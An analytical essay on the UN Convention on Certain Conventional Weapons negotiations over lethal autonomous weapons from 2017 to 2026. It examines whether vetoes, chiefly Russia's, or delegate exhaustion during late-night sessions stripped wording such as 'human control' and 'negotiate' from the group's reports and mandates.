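Between 2017 and 2025, the GGE lost ten days of talks that states had already granted, five because of unpaid bills in 2017 and five during the pandemic. It lost more days to vetoes when states were deciding how many to grant. Russia's objections shortened the 2019 talks by three days and left the 2023 talks ten days shorter than most states wanted.

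### The session that nobody paid for

The December 2016 Review Conference gave the new GGE ten days in 2017. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the first session was planned for April if the finances were in order by 1 March, and for August otherwise. The April session did not take place, and on 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador due to chair that year's annual meeting, cancelled the August session as well. Schmitt (2017), in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks*, attributes the shortage of funds to several states that had not paid their dues, most notably Brazil.

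The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts Falter* reports that Brazil owed 86 per cent of the arrears across four humanitarian disarmament treaties and had last paid its CCW dues in 2010. This seems unlikely to have been a stalling tactic, since Brazil joined Austria and Chile in 2018 in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument. Russia had openly opposed creating the GGE but let the decision through, and nobody blamed it for the missing money. The cancelled week still helped the governments that were content with no new rules.

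In November 2017 the parties agreed on measures to stabilize the budget and granted the GGE ten days for 2018, with a footnote making the schedule depend on "the financial situation". All ten days went ahead. But Boulanin and colleagues report that the parties then rejected the 2018 Chair's proposals for a contingency fund and a voluntary reserve, so later sessions had no protection against budget problems.

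### The early hours of 1 September 2018

In its second 2018 session, the GGE had to agree on a report and recommend what to do next. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists drafts of the conclusions dated 29, 30 and 31 August and 1 September, so delegations had a new version to read every day. Surber (2018), in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*, wrote that the talks ran eight hours over and ended at 1:10 am on Saturday. *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, published by UNA-UK, the British association that supports the UN, puts the approval at 1:15. Surber advised the ICT4Peace Foundation and criticised the campaigners' ethical arguments, so her timing is a useful check on theirs.

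The conditions favoured attrition. Acheson (2018) reports in *Mind the downward spiral* that few delegations seem to have expected to negotiate guiding principles, and that some realised only on Friday that they would have to accept wording that others could later quote against them. Acheson wrote that the work took "stamina and guts", and that delegates shared snacks because there was no dinner.

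A veto by five governments, rather than the late hour, probably decided the recommendation. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States refused anything beyond another year of discussion and called stronger action "premature". Treaty supporters were present and had tabled their own mandate, but the five governments were opposed in principle and would have refused even if the majority had been well rested.

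Some of the other wording went against the military powers. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept principles that mentioned the "benefits" of autonomous weapons, and the word does not appear in the ten principles adopted. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) does, however, include the principle that states should consider using the technology "in upholding compliance with" the law of armed conflict. The United States, which had submitted a working paper on humanitarian benefits that year, therefore kept part of its argument.

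After midnight, the six Latin American governments used the veto as the large powers do, and they shared the work so no single delegation had to use up its goodwill.

The reason human rights dropped out of the principles is less clear. Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to ethics and human rights, while the United States and Russia argued that human rights law does not necessarily apply. The adopted text mentions "relevant ethical perspectives" but not human rights. Acheson recalls wide agreement in 2016 that human rights law was relevant. If the United States and Russia were part of that agreement, their reversal would be a sign of attrition. But the defenders of the human rights references were present and arguing for them, which is evidence against attrition.

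Boulanin and colleagues found the final document much shorter than the Chair's original. Some of the missing material may have gone into the long summary of the discussions that the Chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, attached on his own responsibility. A Chair can use such an annex to keep ideas on paper when the group will not adopt them.

### How the 2019 talks lost three days

The GGE recommended ten days of talks for 2019, and some states wanted twenty. The annual meeting settled on seven and ended at 11:55 pm on Friday 23 November 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018). The campaign held Russia alone responsible, and Boulanin and colleagues also attribute the cut to Russia's insistence.

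A shorter programme was already under discussion before the meeting opened. The documents that UNODA lists for the meeting include a draft budget, dated 20 November, that allowed for only five days of talks on autonomous weapons. The draft does not show who asked for the costing, but it predates the final night by three days. That makes the cut hard to explain as a late surprise or, despite the closing time, as a concession by tired delegates.

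Russia got the seven meeting days it wanted, even though other governments had stayed and were willing to argue. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists 70 speaking turns on the adoption of the final report after the Chair's opening. Russia took 14 of them and China nine. Towards the end, Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Germany, France, Australia and Finland spoke one after another. Some of the turns probably concerned incendiary weapons or mines, which the same report covered.

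Only 24 of the 88 participating states spoke during the adoption, and none was African, although Algeria, Morocco and South Africa had spoken in the general debate. The speakers' list does not show whether the African delegations were tired, absent or content to let others argue.

Some states had a practical reason to want fewer meeting days. Boulanin and colleagues report that several pointed to the cost of sending national delegations. A ministry that has to fly in its only expert pays for every extra week, while one with specialists at a permanent mission in Geneva pays very little, so more meeting time does not necessarily protect small states. But a shorter session can also push work into nights and informal consultations, as happened in 2019, and a single diplomat is least able to cover these.

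### August 2019: two days to agree a report

The GGE had seven meeting days in 2019, a full week in March and only two days in August, when it had to adopt its report. The Chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, tried to make up the time with informal consultations in May, June and August. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists eight drafts between 19 May and 22 August.

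*This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (Acheson 2019) reports that Russia stayed away from all the informal consultations and then asked for changes throughout the text on the first formal day. Russia objected to references to any international law other than the law of armed conflict and tried to remove mentions of human control, ethics and morality. Delegations that had spent the summer on a compromise had two days to defend it. The last meeting closed at 3:08 am on Thursday 22 August 2019.

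The Chair's draft of 19 August differs from the later texts in several places. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) quoted the same mandate wording from the draft as Acheson did, in a statement on 20 August, so the mandate row has two sources.

| Subject | In the drafts | In the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "human control" | "consideration of the human element" |
| Bias in data | Bias "may diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias" | Possible bias in data sets, with no mention of gender or race |
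| Topics for legal, technical and military work | A list of possible subjects | No list |
| Purpose of the next two years | "clarification and development of normative and operational frameworks" | "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework" |
| Meeting days | 15 in 2020 and 15 in 2021 | 10 in 2020 and, tentatively, 10 to 20 in 2021 |

The loss of "human control" fits a veto effect. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW*, names the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom as the most vocal opponents of the term. The United States had consistently rejected it. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa fought for it through the night and put their position on record. France may have opposed the term less firmly than it appeared to, because its armed forces minister had said earlier that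 year that France would not let a machine "escape any form of human control". But this made little difference while the United States and Russia also refused the term.

According to Acheson, nobody had openly objected to the sentence on gender and racial bias, and nobody answered when Ireland and South Africa asked why it had gone. Delegates' exhaustion does not quite explain the loss, since two delegations noticed it. More likely, somebody cut the sentence while shortening the draft, and the Chair did not want to reopen any paragraph in the last hours. A state could also have objected to him privately. If the sentence was cut for length, it was probably lost because the session lasted only two days, and another afternoon might have saved it.

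Acheson contrasts this with the treatment of Russia, whose amendments to every paragraph of the draft conclusions appeared on a screen with the changes marked. She attributes the difference to a bias towards military powers, but the veto is a simpler explanation. The Chair could adopt a report without satisfying Ireland on that sentence because Ireland would not block the whole report over it, whereas everyone knew that Russia might. A Chair who is short of time will naturally give it to the delegation that might block the report.

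The mandate wording took longer to settle. PAX (2019), a Dutch peace organisation, noted that the Chair's draft report had "and development" in square brackets. The United States thought the phrase could only mean a treaty. By November the text had "development" without brackets, but with "consideration" before it and "aspects of" after it. Governments that wanted a treaty and those that did not could each cite part of this wording in support.

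The parties settled that text behind closed doors at the November 2019 annual meeting. *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (Acheson, 2019) describes delegates packed into small rooms without interpreters while the plenary hall stood empty. Several governments objected to the arrangement. Without interpretation, it is harder for diplomats to judge the difference between "consideration" and "development" in a second or third language, and attrition depends on this kind of difficulty. Because the talks were private, there is no public evidence of which delegations the lack of interpretation silenced.

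The sequence from November 2018 to August 2019 shows how the two effects can reinforce each other. Russia used a veto to shorten the talks. This pushed the drafting into informal meetings, which Russia could ignore, and into one very long night, in which at least one uncontested sentence disappeared. Russia may not have planned these consequences, and its only certain gain was fewer days of talks.

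### The pandemic and the dispute over hybrid meetings

The pandemic made it impossible to hold the 2020 sessions in June and August as planned, and states then disagreed about hybrid meetings, with some delegates in the room and others on video. Governments can have good reasons to object to this format. Diplomats reach many compromises in corridors, and a remote delegate can lose the connection just as the Chair asks whether anyone objects. A delegation that prefers no outcome can also use these reasons as a pretext, and the public record of the dispute does not show which objections were sincere.

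The GGE met for five days in September 2020. It did not agree on a report, and the Chair issued his own summary the following April. In 2021 it met for twenty days, the most the 2019 decision allowed, so the pandemic delayed the work more than it reduced it.

The 2021 talks are therefore a fair test of whether time was the main obstacle. The GGE had twenty days, four times as many as in 2020, but still ended on Wednesday 8 December without recommending a mandate. UNA-UK attributes this to a small group of states that included India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, writes that Russia and others blocked the report itself. UNA-UK's account is more precise, because the GGE did finalise a report, but without its most important recommendation.

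### December 2021: "our position has not changed"

The Sixth Review Conference opened the following week, and its last day was the clearest case of a veto in these years. Acheson reports in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* that the Russian delegation answered one proposal after another with "our position has not changed". The conference dropped three days of talks on mines other than anti-personnel mines, a separate agenda item on incendiary weapons, and a reference to the harm caused by cluster munitions. It gave the GGE ten days for 2022, though everyone else in that discussion wanted more, including the United States, which asked for two extra days. Cuba supported Russia on each of these points.

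The dispute had nearly every sign of a veto. Russia objected constantly, and the delegations opposing it stayed and protested at length. Spain argued that if every delegation but one could accept more days, consensus should reflect that. Sixteen governments jointly declared that states should invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom".

The cluster munitions reference is the exception, because Russia had agreed to that language before. By the test in the table of signs, its removal suggests that Russia could have accepted the wording and was using the end of the conference to get more than it needed. Even so, the other states could have defended the reference only by risking the whole document.

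Acheson suspects that some governments kept quiet and let Russia do the "dirty work". If so, Russia's firmness was not the only obstacle. But the United States and Russia, which both oppose a treaty, wanted different amounts of discussion, since the United States asked for more meeting days.

### The 2022 sessions

The first 2022 session opened on 7 March, eleven days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) shows that the GGE met informally from 9 to 11 March and did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, the first day of the second session. Only seven of its ten scheduled days that year were formal. The report does not explain why. Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025) later listed insistence on informal meetings among the procedural arguments that some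 states had used to prevent substantive debate.

Delegations can try out ideas in informal meetings, and the Chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, held six further days of informal consultations between April and June. But the group cannot take decisions in these meetings, and they may be closed to outsiders. Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, writes that Russia repeatedly kept civil society out of informal meetings that had once been open.

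In July the GGE discussed substance on Monday and Tuesday and worked on its draft report from Tuesday to Friday. It adopted a revised draft "as orally amended" on Friday 29 July. Acheson complains that the states stripped the final draft of its substance and simply renewed the mandate. The adopted text supports this criticism. It lists the options that delegations had proposed, from a binding instrument to no new measures, without choosing among them. Its firmest sentence on the human role says that people who plan and conduct attacks "must comply with international humanitarian law", which was already required. Its conclusions do not include the phrase "human control".

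The new mandate is nearly a copy of the old one, and in effect adds only the verb "intensify". In December 2021 the Review Conference told the group "to consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In July 2022, after four days of drafting, the group recommended that it "intensify the consideration of proposals" and elaborate the same measures.

Attrition explains little of this, because the delegations spent most of the week on the report and had enough time for drafting. They could not find wording that every state would accept. The March dispute may still have mattered, because with a working agenda the GGE could have spent three more formal days in the spring looking for a compromise before anyone had to draft the text.

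That November most states wanted twenty meeting days for 2023, but Russia accepted ten. Acheson adds that delegations argued for hours over whether to include the document number of a past report.

### What changed in 2023

In the GGE's May 2023 report, states agreed that they must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. They also accepted that they may have to limit the targets of autonomous weapons and the duration, area and scale of their operation. These limits follow from existing law, and the report left open whether new law was needed.

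The GGE had ten days and decided by consensus in both 2022 and 2023, but its 2022 report was almost empty and its 2023 report was useful, so the number of days cannot be the main explanation. The three informal days in 2022 may account for part of the difference. Timing and content probably account for more. The March 2022 session opened in the second week of a war, and the 2023 text stayed within the existing position of the United States, the United Kingdom and their partners that the current law of armed conflict is enough if states apply it properly. As in the earlier numerical example, the draft moved into the range that the blocking states would accept.

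In November 2023, Russia objected to observers participating in the annual meeting, so the states held the whole meeting informally and negotiated the outcome in private, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. They agreed no language on incendiary weapons, but they did agree the three-year mandate on "elements of an instrument" that led to the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will called the mandate weak, but it was the first to mention an instrument. Since it came out of the most closed meeting of the period, it shows that disrupted procedure does not always lead to a poorer text.

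### Thirty-one minutes in November 2025

The 2025 annual meeting was meant to last three days but lasted only 31 minutes, on 12 November. Delegations skipped the general debate, adopted a final report, and set the dates for the 2026 sessions.

Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, who presided, told the meeting that he had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short. He added that this set no precedent. Few governments were willing to take CCW offices, but someone would agree to chair a brief meeting with nothing controversial on its agenda. Varella's account does not attribute the meeting's brevity to the UN's cash shortage that year.

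No state vetoed any wording that day, and no delegation could have been tired. The meeting had a working paper based on a statement Brazil had read out in September for 42 states, declaring that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Under the original timetable, those states could have spent part of three days pressing the others for a reply, but the shortened timetable included no debate in which to do so.

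## How two texts changed on their final nights in 2026

At their 31-minute meeting in November 2025, the parties confirmed the GGE's last ten days, five in March 2026 and five from 31 August to 4 September. The group had to use them to finish the "set of elements of an instrument" that its mandate required, and the Review Conference had to decide in November 2026 what would come next. The group's final session and the Review Conference both ran past midnight on their last Friday, and at both, states that wanted a treaty accepted the loss of wording they had defended earlier in the week.

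These nights are easier to study than those of 2018 and 2019, because the UN now publishes automatic transcripts of its public sittings. The transcripts contain errors and have no official status, but they show what many delegations wanted before the talks moved behind closed doors. Most of the evidence about the closed talks comes from people who support a treaty.

### What delegations feared in March

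On the last afternoon of the March session, Pakistan's delegate asked the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, not to let the group repeat its experience of 2023. The United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his memory of his first GGE. At one or two in the morning, delegates were asked, "Can you live with it?" Large pieces of good text suddenly seemed hard to accept, he recalled, and "we ended up deleting almost everything from the report". The 2023 report was still the most useful the group had produced until then, so the draft before that night must have been considerably stronger.

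Belgium feared a "deleting through consensus spree" and suggested a report that would preserve the rolling text without requiring every delegation to endorse every word, much as the Chair had attached his own summary in 2018. Pakistan preferred an annex, while Russia wanted the agreed ideas in the report's conclusions. In den Bosch put them in the conclusions, where every word needed every delegation's consent. An annex alone would not have removed that requirement, since the group had needed consensus on its 2019 guiding principles even though they were annexed.

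Russia also asked for time. Its delegate wanted a first draft of the report by the beginning of June because Moscow needed to coordinate several agencies, which would take longer over the summer holidays. He added that if the group ran out of time or diplomatic skill and made no recommendations to the Review Conference, it would "really not be a tragedy". He was speaking only about recommendations, and he promised to help the Chair reach a substantive result. Still, a government that is calm about ending without recommendations has less to lose from that outcome than one that hopes for a treaty.

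In den Bosch issued a new rolling text on 5 June and the draft final report on 7 July. He consulted the parties informally five times between 19 June and 25 August, met observers once, and circulated further suggested wording on 11 August. Delegations therefore had much more preparation than in 2019, when they had two formal days for the report and Russia stayed away from the informal talks. But Austria had warned in March that some delegations found it hard to attend informal consultations.

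### The draft that entered the last week

The 18 December version of the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use of autonomous weapons. It said that states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". States should also limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and be able to switch a weapon off in time. The text did not require weapons to be predictable or reliable. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that participants noticed this gap at an online consultation in January.

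By July the draft contained such a requirement. Paragraph 39(c) required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That means users should know what the weapon will do, it should do so consistently, and people should be able to reconstruct and understand why it struck a target. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, listed the paragraph among the provisions it wanted states to keep. The ICRC connected it to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, since a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot limit them to lawful targets.

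The draft had also lost text since December, long before any late-night session. The December version asked states to "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC pointed out that the July draft no longer restricted the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It wanted the restriction back because other targets can change status. A civilian bus that carried soldiers for an hour may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. A Chair who expects an objection can remove a sentence months before the final session, and the record of that session will not show this effect of the veto.

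On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. It also asked for a small change so that "human" would apply to both "judgment" and "control".

### Thirty hours of room time

In den Bosch opened the session on 31 August by telling delegates, "We have this room available for only 30 more hours," according to the United Nations transcript. That came to 14 minutes for each of the 128 parties, or about 80 minutes for each of the 22 paragraphs in the set of elements. He cancelled the general debate, cut rights of reply to two minutes and announced informal consultations for Tuesday and Thursday evening.

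Russia agreed that morning to confirm the rules of procedure, but said the decision would become "null and void" if observers politicised the work or accused a state party. It added that the arrangement applied only to this session and set no precedent. The Chair took note of the remark and moved on to the next item. Human Rights Watch was able to speak the following day.

Early on Thursday 3 September, the Chair circulated a revised draft and gave delegations until 12:30 to read it. The biggest deletion was the old paragraph 34, on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully. According to that day's United Nations transcript, some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. The Chair had found no alternative verb, so he removed the paragraph and left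 the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil publicly regretted the deletion.

This is about as clear a veto effect as any in the record, because the objection was already known, defenders of the deleted language were present, and the deletion came in the morning with a day and a half left.

Most of the delegations that responded then asked the others to stop diluting the draft. Switzerland described it as "a possible landing zone" and a minimum basis, and warned that any further dilution would put the whole package at risk. Brazil called further dilution "untenable". France, Canada and South Korea could accept the text as it stood, and Australia was broadly supportive. The opposition had clearly narrowed since 2018, when South Korea and Australia were among five states that refused anything beyond another year of discussion.

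The Chair moved the unsettled paragraphs on human judgement and control to an informal meeting on Thursday evening, after another evening meeting on Wednesday. By Friday, anyone covering those paragraphs alone had worked at least two evenings that week.

### Friday night

UNODA's list of meetings shows no formal session on Friday morning. The afternoon's public sitting was short, and its published recording now runs nine minutes. Delegations seem to have spent most of the day drafting informally.

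In den Bosch used the public sitting to record how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. The United Nations transcript shows that the definition depended on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Under those proposals, a state could have argued that a drone with an autonomous attack mode fell outside the text because it was built mainly for something else. Governments that wanted a narrower text therefore did not win every point, although a Chair's statement is weaker protection than words in the report.

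Türkiye then read out the reservations it had meant to give when the group adopted the report, explaining that it would not be possible to give them at that point. It would join consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations. It understood "must" in the text to describe duties a state already had. It also wanted nothing in the report to restrict legitimate research, development and industrial activity.

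The Chair finally proposed that the group "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7:30 pm in another room. Under this diplomatic custom, decisions made overnight are treated as if they were made on the last authorised day. Human Rights Watch puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September, but In den Bosch later told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the group had adopted the report on Friday 4 September. That is the official date, so a count of late closings based only on official dates would miss this one. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) writes of "the night of Friday, 4 September", which fits both accounts.

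The table compares the wording before and after. Some of the changes came before Friday.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | No requirement | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | None of the four terms |
| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | A human assesses compliance with the law and ethical considerations | No reference |
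| Relevant law | "international law, in particular IHL" (the law of armed conflict) | "applicable international law, in particular IHL" | The law of armed conflict only |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if no lawful use is possible | Kept, with "shall" | Deleted on 3 September |
| Design and development | Rules apply to "design, development, and use" | Kept | References removed |

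In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the report still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This partly makes up for the loss of predictability from the text, but a user can understand that a weapon is erratic without being able to predict what it will do.

The report also affirms the need for human judgement and control. In the automatic transcripts, Türkiye refers to "control and human judgment", and the Chair uses the same phrase a week later. If that is the adopted wording, "human" applies only to "judgment", which is the ambiguity Human Rights Watch had tried to prevent.

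### Did fatigue or the veto remove the words?

Some of the deletions match what the objecting governments had long wanted. Russia and the United States had resisted references to human rights law in 2018, and in 2019 Russia objected to including any law other than the law of armed conflict. The wider reference to international law would probably have been deleted even if the delegates had been rested. The deletion of references to design and development also matches Türkiye's concern for its industry, though the public record does not show who insisted on it.

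The predictability clause is harder to classify. By Thursday morning, some delegations had objected that terms in paragraph 39 were, in their view, not agreed terms in the law of armed conflict and had no shared meaning. An objection that early suggests a veto. The Chair had added an explanation of each term, which should have satisfied a government worried only about vagueness. Either the objection went deeper, or delegations could not agree on technical definitions in a day and a half. Deleting a clause is much faster than defining its terms, so delegations that are running out of time tend to delete it.

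The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 that include "traceable" and "reliable", half of the disputed terms. If the United States was among the objectors, it had previously accepted those two terms for its own forces but may still have refused to make them an international standard.

The deletion of the ethics reference looks most like an attrition effect. All the parties in the GGE, including Russia and the United States, had accepted "relevant ethical perspectives" in the 2018 principles, and similar words had been in the rolling text since at least December. The heading of the December text stated that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on its wording, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the Chair's team had just made changes that delegations had yet to discuss. A change of policy in Washington since 2018 could also explain the deletion.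 If the policy did not change, there was probably a version of the sentence that everyone could have accepted, and more time might have produced it.

Austria complained in September that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. By the Thursday evening of the Review Conference in November, Løvold wrote, the draft mandate was suffering "death by a thousand paper cuts", as the GGE report had in September. Many small amendments can wear down a majority more effectively than one large one, because each deletion is too minor to justify losing the whole report, and each takes time and goodwill to resist. The delegation proposing them uses much less of either.

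UNODA lists no draft between Thursday's revision and the final report, so outsiders cannot tell in what order the deletions were made or who was still present for each. On Thursday, Switzerland and Brazil called further dilution unacceptable, yet both joined the consensus on a thinner text a day later. There were enough of them to object, but they probably decided that a weak report was better than none after three years, and the others could guess that they would.

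### Two verdicts on the September report

In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". He stressed that the group had agreed by consensus on a definition, prohibitions and measures for human control, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory committee, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Britain, China and Russia also welcomed the agreement. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen announced it as positive news from Geneva. The Italian Foreign Ministry saw "a positive signal" at a time of geopolitical division. Before the session, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had said in her opening message that consensus on a set of elements would give states a solid foundation for later decisions and show the value of multilateralism.

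Human Rights Watch found the report "significantly watered down", and Austria found its ambition "quite below our expectations", yet both considered it good enough to begin negotiations on a treaty. They were comparing the report with the July draft, while the Chair was comparing it with the mandate he had received in 2023, against which it can look better. From the list the ICRC had published in August, the report kept the definition and the principle of human judgement and control but dropped the predictability and reliability requirements, which the ICRC had called essential.

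The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide "by consensus" on the possible form of future work. The second recommendation gave any delegation that opposed a vote in November a new text to cite. Support for a treaty had meanwhile grown. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, up from 66 parties in August.

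### Who may speak, and when

The dispute over observers, which the Chair had contained in September, halted the CCW's work in November. Russia set conditions on when observers could speak, which left the annual meetings on explosive remnants of war and on mines, on 12 and 13 November, without agendas.

Russia's delegate said the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer". Germany and other EU members replied that the conditions would "upend the powers" of the conference president by letting one delegation cut observers off. According to Løvold, the United States and Panama also objected, and the United Kingdom complained that hearing observers last would suggest they had nothing to contribute.

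The United States and Russia both opposed a treaty, but the procedural dispute does not appear to have been a joint effort to use up time. If it had been, Washington would have had no reason to resist Moscow's terms.

The EU had less to lose than the ICRC and the non-governmental groups, because all 27 of its members are parties to the CCW and could have condemned the war in Ukraine in their own names. Those organizations had no such alternative, and a rule that let one government cut them off would have remained in force after the dispute with the EU ended. Both sides prolonged the dispute, because Russia would not drop its condition and the EU members would not accept it, though Russia was the one that had changed the established practice.

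Diplomats looked for a compromise over the weekend but found none. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the Review Conference's opening day, Monday 16 November. Løvold writes that Russia blocked the agenda. The conference had only five days, and its talks on the mandate later took place behind closed doors.

The lost time may have pushed more of the work into the evenings, but it probably did not change the outcome. The two governments resisted binding negotiations to the end, as predicted in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times from the morning the conference opened.

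### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference was considering a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. About a dozen states eventually backed the shorter deadline.

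Løvold followed the on-screen text through the last two days. His account of the order in which it changed is the best available, although he works for a fund that supports a treaty and some of what he reports comes from informal conversations outside the meetings.

| Time | Verb | What states would produce | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" | A legally binding protocol | New rules on autonomous weapons |
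| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", in brackets | "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", in brackets | Mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations | A "framework protocol" | "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiations | A "protocol", then a mixed instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then a mixed instrument without it | Binding and non-binding elements |
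| About 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument" | "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" | No reference to prohibitions or restrictions |
| Just before 5:00 | The conference adopts the mandate | "an instrument" | Legal status left open |

The alternative verb offered on Thursday came from the GGE's expiring mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" elements. Adopting it would have meant another round of the same work. The content had also shrunk, since a protocol that mainly codifies existing law adds little for governments that already accept it.

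Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" seems to have been an attempt at a compromise each side could interpret its own way. According to Løvold, nobody really knew what it meant, because the CCW is itself a framework treaty with protocols attached. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times, quoted another part of the draft that would have had states "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures".

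The conference was due to end at 6 pm on Friday. Reuters reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor that day with objections and minor amendments, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, as the deadline approached. The talks had run into late evenings that week. One diplomat saw positions converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched".

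Overnight, the states that wanted a treaty first gave up the certainty of a protocol, then the presumption of one. At two in the morning their text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but it left the legal status of the result open. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and within 90 minutes both were gone.

The change of verb matters less by itself than the headlines suggest. "Elaborate" can describe treaty-making, as in 2019, when the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty. But that mandate named a convention, whereas the CCW's names only "an instrument". The word was also familiar in the CCW, since Russia had accepted it in the December 2021 mandate, where the object was "possible measures".

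The majority first gave up "protocol" while trying to keep "negotiate", and lost both. A mandate to "elaborate a protocol" would have been much more useful to it than one to "negotiate an instrument" of unknown status. Russia and the United States would probably have refused the first mandate too, since both oppose binding rules and not just the word "negotiate". But if fatigue hurt the majority in November, it may have done so by making delegates less likely to notice that "protocol" was the more important word to keep.

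### Instructions from Moscow

Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had insisted he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold calls this a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments and his own at the same time. A negotiator whose government gives him little room can gain from saying so, because the others know that pressing him personally is useless.

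If the report is accurate, a veto removed "negotiate", because the negotiator across the table could not have agreed to it. Other evidence also points to a veto. At the September preparatory committee, Russia had said it hoped a new mandate would keep the GGE "a forum for discussions". The words it objected to conflicted with that position, and the conference removed them after 2:00 but went no further.

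Russia could have been bluffing about its instructions. This was hard to test at two on Saturday morning in Geneva, when it was four in Moscow and nobody could reasonably ask the delegation to call home for a new decision. But the Russian government had known about the proposal before the conference and had a week to respond. If it left its delegation without permission to negotiate all week, it had in effect decided against negotiations. Another day in Geneva would have changed little unless other governments had used it to apply pressure in Moscow.

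The majority's fear of failure probably did more than its tiredness to produce the final text. On Friday, before the last concessions, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands" and that having no deal would be "terrible for the world". Brazil was one of the seven states leading the push for a treaty within a year. When a leading supporter says it cannot accept failure, a state that minds failure less has good reason to hold out. Meyer may only have been trying to encourage compromise, and the GGE would have lapsed without a decision. Even so, his remark is hard to reconcile with a credible threat to walk away, the majority's main means of moving Russia's limit.

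The public accounts of the November night do not show who had left by 3:30, so attrition may have affected smaller points, such as the sentence about what the instrument would contain. The evidence that a veto determined the verb and the legal status is much stronger than any evidence that exhaustion did. The September case is less clear, because the objecting states had agreed to a substantive text and were bargaining over its details, where the earlier numerical example suggests time and staff matter most.

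### The stated reasons and the reactions

In September, Russia said that the law of armed conflict already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it did "not see any convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons can have large advantages, which could reduce harm in war. It also said that human control matters but that each state should choose its form. The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient.

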